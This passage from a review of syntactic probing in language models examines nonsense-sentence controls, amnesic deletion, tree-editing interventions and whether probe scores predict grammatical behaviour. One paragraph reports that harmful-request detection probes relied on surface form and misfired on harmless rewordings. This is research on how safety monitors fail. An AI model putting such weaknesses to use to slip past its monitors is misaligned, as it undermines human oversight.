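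So a model can learn grammar from guessing words when there is nothing else to learn. BERT was trained on real text, where meaning also helps to guess a hidden word, and a probe on BERT can draw on both grammar and meaning.

### Nonsense that keeps the grammar intact

If an experimenter replaces "enjoyed" with any other past-tense verb, "I enjoyed your presentations" may become "I slept your presentations". This is ungrammatical as well as nonsensical, because "sleep" can't take an object. A probe may therefore fail on it because the grammar is broken, not because the meaning is missing. Arps and colleagues criticized the 2021 corpus and their own 2022 sentences for this problem, and built SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies), a set of treebanks, to fix it.

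SPUD replaces only content words. Each replacement must appear elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech and the same types of links, so SPUD can replace a verb that has an object only with another verb that takes one. Further rules handle details such as the choice between "a" and "an" in English and whether a French adjective goes before or after its noun. The treebanks cover Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

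To check the results, human raters compared SPUD sentences with others from the 2018 method of Gulordava and colleagues, which matches words on part of speech and grammatical form:

| Language | Sentences rated | SPUD, grammatical | 2018 method, grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 78.2% | 35.9% |
| German | 153 | 72.5% | 9.5% |
| French | 30 | 86.7% | 0% |

The samples are small, and only one person rated the French sentences, but the differences are large. Even SPUD produced ungrammatical sentences about a fifth of the time in English. The raters did not see the 2021 corpus, and the criticism seems less serious for invented words, since giving "povicate" an object breaks no known rule. Matching on part of speech alone is still used. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes shuffling words that way to make a Jabberwocky version of a large training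 corpus.

For the probing experiment, Arps and colleagues returned to the 2021 design and trained their probe only on ordinary text. They used DepProbe, a linear probe that predicts the direction and type of each link as well as its position. Its attachment score is the percentage of words for which it finds the right governing word. Unlike UUAS, this score counts a reversed link as an error.

In English, multilingual BERT's attachment score fell 3.8 points, from 74.2 to 70.4. The score for mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right, started lower, at 58.9, and fell 5.5 points. In French, German and Russian, scores fell by 3.2 to 4.4 points for multilingual BERT and by 5.4 to 6.8 for mGPT. The largest falls were in Arabic, at 7.3 points for multilingual BERT and 12.6 for mGPT. The results varied little with the random choice of replacement words, with a standard deviation of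 at most 0.35 points.

Because the probe keeps most of its score on nonsense, Arps and colleagues concluded that it learns syntax independently of meaning. That argument alone is not strong, since a probe on layer 0, which has no access to context, already scores 45.6 in English. Better evidence is that the layer-0 score fell by 3.5 points, almost as much as the full model's, so multilingual BERT's lead over its own layer 0 barely changed, from 28.6 points on ordinary text to 28.3 on nonsense. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of probe. It reports that probes trained to tell grammatical sentences from corrupted ones respond to grammar and not to plausibility.

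### Words that rarely occur together

The largest drop in probe performance appears in Chervenak's *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, a University of Maryland paper from about 2025. Chervenak ran Hewitt and Manning's own code on nonsense sentences made of real words and designed to be as odd as possible.

Each replacement had to match the original word's part-of-speech tag and its category in a detailed grammar that specifies what a word combines with. As in SPUD, this controls for whether a verb takes an object. Chervenak generated ten candidates for each sentence and measured the association between each pair of new words by how often they shared a sentence in the corpus. Chervenak then chose the candidate whose strongest association was the lowest of the ten. For "The company is being acquired", one good candidate was "The freezer is being adjourned".

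Chervenak then ran an ordinary parser on the new sentences and discarded any whose tree no longer matched the original's. Two people with experience diagramming sentences also compared 80 pairs and agreed that the structure was the same in 68.

On 500 sentences that passed the parser's check, the structural probe's UUAS fell from 76.4 to 52.4. On the 68 that both raters had confirmed, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6. An ordinary parser had found the right tree for all 500, so the trees could still be recovered.

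A score of 52.4 is low. On the same treebank, Hewitt and Manning got 48.9 just by linking each word to the next, and 59.8 from an untrained network. Their scores are for ordinary sentences and a different sample of the treebank, and Chervenak reports no baselines for the nonsense. Still, it is surprising that a trained BERT does so little better than a method that ignores what the words are.

If meaning had been helping the probe, links between two content words should have lost the most accuracy, and they did lose more than links between a content word and a function word (p = 0.041). But some links that depend little on meaning also got worse. In one sentence, the probe correctly linked "a" to "share" before the substitution but linked it to "$14" afterward. Chervenak had not expected links to articles to get worse. The paper concludes that the structural probe does not detect syntax alone,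 but it does not determine how much syntax the vectors contain.

Chervenak compares the 24-point fall with the 2021 result for BERT, where UUAS fell from 78.9 to 67.1, and takes the larger fall as further evidence that the probe uses meaning. But the 2021 figures are for the perceptron probe, and Chervenak used the structural probe. In a footnote, Chervenak justifies the comparison on the grounds that the two probes gave similar results in 2021. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored them on different measures, so their results can't show that the probes perform similarly. When both probes were scored by UUAS in 2020, their scores on ordinary English text differed by 11 points.

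### Why the falls differ

These are the English results for probes trained on ordinary text and tested on nonsense:

| Nonsense | Model and probe | Measure | Ordinary text | Nonsense | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words, 2021 | BERT, perceptron probe | UUAS | 78.9 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| SPUD | Multilingual BERT, DepProbe | Attachment score | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| SPUD, matched on part of speech only | Multilingual BERT, DepProbe | Attachment score | 74.2 | 66.0 | 8.2 |
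| Words that rarely occur together | BERT, structural probe | UUAS | 76.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |

Of the possible explanations for the fall in scores, only ungrammatical sentences have been tested directly. Arps and colleagues made a second version of SPUD that kept the language-specific rules but matched words only on part of speech. Scores then fell by 8.2 points instead of 3.8 in English, and by 4.7 instead of 3.4 in German. The looser rule also allows more replacements, so bad grammar may not account for the whole difference, but it can clearly lower a probe's score by several points.

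It can't account for Chervenak's result, because the method controlled for objects and the fall was still 21.6 points on the sentences both raters had approved.

The share of words replaced may matter more. SPUD replaced only 59% of English verbs and 38% of all English words and punctuation marks, because its strict matching often finds no substitute. When both words in a link are unchanged, their meanings can still help the probe. Chervenak seems to have replaced nearly all the content words, though the paper doesn't give a figure. The 2022 study offers some support for this explanation, because RoBERTa lost 5.5 points with a third of the words replaced and 10.7 with two thirds. But those probes were trained on nonsense, and nobody varied the share for a probe trained only on ordinary text.

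Another possible explanation is that Chervenak chose unrelated words. SPUD picks its substitutes at random, so some combinations make sense by accident, while Chervenak's method was designed to avoid sensible combinations. A simple test would be to run the probe on the nine rejected candidates for each sentence as well, but the paper doesn't include one. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that a word's predictability hardly affects probes, which counts against this explanation.

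Picking the word pairs with the lowest association may also have favoured rare words. Two words that each occur once in the corpus will almost never share a sentence, so their measured association is close to zero. BERT learns less about rare words and is more likely to split them into fragments, so some of the problems with invented words could have returned. This is an inference from the formula, since Chervenak does not report how common the chosen words were.

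The remaining possible explanations are differences in the language model, probe, measure and treebank. The choice of language model probably matters little, since RoBERTa and GPT-2 both lost 3.6 points on the English SPUD sentences. SPUD's English sentences come from the web, and Chervenak's come from the *Wall Street Journal*, where sentences tend to be longer. Neither study ran both probes on the same nonsense sentences, although the code for both is public and the experiment would need little compute.

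All the real-word studies also assume that their sentences are nonsense, but readers may disagree. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from five collections of supposedly implausible or meaningless sentences and asked people how much sense each one made. By these ratings, only 45.5% were purely nonsensical, falling to 24.5% when a language model had supplied a context. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale once a context described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

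Agreement between the raters was low, and none of the probing corpora were among the five collections. But some SPUD sentences also still make sense, such as the English sentence "Kim, I spoke with Google yesterday about this". That example comes from a list of unusually predictable ones, and at least three quarters of SPUD sentences were harder for the language models to predict than the originals. To the extent that SPUD sentences keep some meaning, the 3.8-point fall understates how much the probe relies on meaning.

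## What a probe's score shows about a model, 2021 to 2026

Tests on nonsense sentences show whether a probe picks up grammar or something else. To draw conclusions about the language model, researchers also need to know whether its representations contain the grammar and whether it uses that grammar to predict words. A probe could pass every nonsense test even if the model's predictions didn't depend on grammar.

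*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, explains why a probe's score can't settle whether a model uses the property the probe predicts. Researchers train the probe after the language model, on a different task, and the probe's score doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. The survey describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so a model gained nothing by representing it. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's vectors.

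Whether the representations contain grammar depends on what "contain" means, as Pimentel and colleagues had argued. In the survey, Belinkov suggests making relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one model than from another. To test whether a model uses the property, Belinkov recommends interventions, which are experiments that change the representations and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

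### What else a probe may rely on

A probe can also do well by relying on word distance, rather than meaning, instead of grammar, because linked words are often neighbours. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested for this with the structural probe and the polar probe, an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link. The researchers trained both probes on the English Web Treebank, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had also used, with vectors from BERT-large and two much larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

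The probes missed more links when the two words were far apart or deep in the tree. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For links ten levels down, the trained probes did about as well as the raw vectors without a probe. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", which makes the tree wrong. These results support Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's worry that a good overall score can hide such errors.

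The probes still did far better overall than a baseline that uses only distance in the sentence. The polar probe also made fewer errors when only the subject matched the verb in number than when both nouns did, so it seems to make some use of agreement, which is grammatical information.

Word predictability, on the other hand, had little effect. The researchers measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives it, and found that the probes performed about as well on links between surprising words as on links between other words. They inferred that probes should perform better on nonsense than on long or deep links, but did not test any nonsense.

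Taken as a comparison, the inference fits the 2021 result, since BERT's 11.8-point fall on invented words is much smaller than 40 points. But it doesn't follow that meaning has no effect on a probe. Nearly all sentences in a treebank make sense, so even their surprising words usually fit the words around them, unlike invented words and random substitutes. In "The committee hired Okonkwo", for example, the name is very hard to predict, but it makes sense for a committee to hire a person.

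Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied a similar swap to probes that detect harmful requests to chatbots. They replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the grammar and length. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 points because the probes kept flagging the harmless versions. It mostly recovered when the researchers also reworded those versions. These probes were supposed to detect meaning but relied on form, the reverse of what Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suspected of syntactic probes. The language models classified ordinary harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly when asked directly, so Wang and colleagues blame the probes rather than the models. They do not report how the models classified the swapped requests, which would be a fairer comparison.

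### Deleting a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about that property. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, deleting information about them should make its predictions worse.

They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then removed from the vectors the directions that the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Any damage to the vectors may hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

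BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, and got it right 94% of the time before any deletion:

| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

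The result for parts of speech is clear, because deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. The result for link types is much weaker. The vectors in this version of BERT have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions left very little information of any kind. BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words, a task it was trained on, fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether the deleted directions were random or chosen to remove link types. The comparison therefore can't show whether BERT uses link types for this task.

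Phrase boundaries show the difference between information that a probe can extract and information that a model uses. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information from BERT's last layer, BERT got no worse at guessing hidden words. They suggest that earlier layers may have already used the information. Deleting linguistic information from the middle layers did make BERT worse at guessing hidden words, though only slightly for phrase beginnings.

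Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion (p = 0.871). But with six data points, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

Deletion also has the problem that the nonsense tests exposed. The experimenter deletes whatever the probe relies on, so if the probe relies partly on meaning, deletion removes some meaning too, which may be why BERT's predictions get worse. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may use any feature that correlates with the property. As a check, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for link types, so deleting link types had removed other information as well. Later methods seem more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*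 (2025) reports that both methods pass controls for lost information that the original method fails.

### Editing the tree

An experimenter can also change the grammatical information in a model's vectors instead of deleting it. Tucker, Qian and Levy did this in *What if This Modified That?* (2021), using ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word can be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, or "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. If a model uses syntax, changing the syntax tree encoded in its vectors should change which word it predicts.

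They trained a syntactic probe on BERT's vectors, froze it, and adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. They then ran the edited vectors through BERT's remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Edits made with probes for syntactic distance had the effect that grammar predicts. The single-phrase tree made plural verbs more likely than the two-clause tree did, and this effect was clearest when the probe had three layers instead of one linear map. The edits had no consistent effect when made with probes for a word's depth in the tree, although those probes also scored well. None of the probes produced a consistent effect on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions.

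The distance result is better evidence than any probe score that BERT uses syntax. Both edits start from the same sentence and differ only in the target tree. If the probe had picked up only which words plausibly go together, there would be little reason for the edits to make "were" more likely than "was".

The failures were misleading. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that BERT stores syntactic information redundantly. They estimated that one half of a word's vector carries 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about the word's depth in the syntax tree and the other half carries 2.6, while the whole vector carries 2.7. A probe can therefore learn to read one copy while the model uses another, in which case editing the probe's copy has no effect.

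To solve this, the researchers hid a random part of each vector while training the probe, which forced it to use every copy. These "dropout probes" were slightly worse at parsing, but edits made with them had larger effects. Edits made with the depth probes now had an effect, as did edits to the question-answering model. That model gave better answers about sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green" when the researchers edited its vectors toward the correct tree. Edits still had no effect on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, but both had given the same answer to every ambiguous prompt before any edits.

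A probe with a higher score can be a worse guide to what the model uses. A failed edit is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use syntax, since the question-answering model seemed not to use it until the probe improved.

### Comparing 32 models

If probes measure a model's knowledge of grammar, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. Manning, who co-invented the structural probe, was one of the researchers.

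The test of grammatical behaviour was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable English and the other is not, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

They trained three probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, an orthogonal version that rotates the vectors and rescales each axis, and a probe that predicts each word's governing word. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at the layer under study. This removes the part that a word carries into every sentence, but not what later layers add. If a middle layer adds that dogs are likely to bark, the probe can still use that information, so the subtraction is a weaker safeguard than a test on nonsense sentences.

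They then ran each model's best probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and used regression to see whether the scores predicted the model's accuracy on the pairs:

| Probe | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 |
| Governing word | 0.0 | 0.998 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a probe score 10 points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, and the structural probe's score explains only about 5% of the variation between models.

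Even a significant slope might have meant only that better models have better vectors for every purpose. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts the distance between two words of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors like fastText. If this probe also predicted grammatical behaviour, the syntactic probes' success would not be evidence about syntax.

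Agarwal and colleagues looked at BLiMP's 13 grammatical topics separately. The structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, for no obvious reason, so the researchers warn against reading much into a single correlation. For subject-verb agreement, which should depend heavily on syntax, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and not significant.

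An overall score might miss a relationship that depends on one link. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers therefore checked whether the structural probe found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model passed on the same pair. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. The researchers also compared whole-sentence probe scores between the pairs each model passed and those it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher scores on the pairs they passed.

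Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probes do not predict grammatical behaviour, and that direct tests such as BLiMP remain the best way to measure it. This is a good reason not to rank models by probe scores, but it doesn't show that any particular model ignores syntax. Suppose all 32 models store syntax trees and use them, but some store them in a form that is easier to recover with a linear map. Probe scores would then differ between models for reasons unrelated to how well they handle grammar.

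The sample is also small. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope, which is consistent with either no relationship or a modest one. The study did not include interventions. Agarwal and colleagues say that without a correlation there was nothing to test for causation, but the experiments with dropout probes found a causal effect inside individual models without needing a correlation across models.

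### Grammar layer by layer

Researchers still use the structural probe to study how models build syntax, often without a nonsense control. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained a probe on the vectors up to each layer of BERT and recorded where the probe's score improved. Links inside small phrases, such as "the brilliant architect", appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. In GPT-2, both kinds appeared at about the same depth.

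They also looked for a connection with mistakes in subject-verb agreement. When the smaller version of BERT made a mistake, the main verb's links tended to appear too early. In the larger version, they tended to appear too late. They suggest that there is a best time to connect the verb, but the evidence is weak because the two versions made only 16 and 17 mistakes in 1,000 sentences and showed opposite patterns.

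Meaning could also partly explain the order in which a probe finds grammatical links across BERT's layers. If information about which subjects suit which verbs becomes available only in higher layers, a probe that uses it will find the verb's links late, even if BERT encodes the grammar earlier. The paper lists this kind of influence among its limitations and suggests a future control using Jabberwocky sentences, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had introduced four years earlier.
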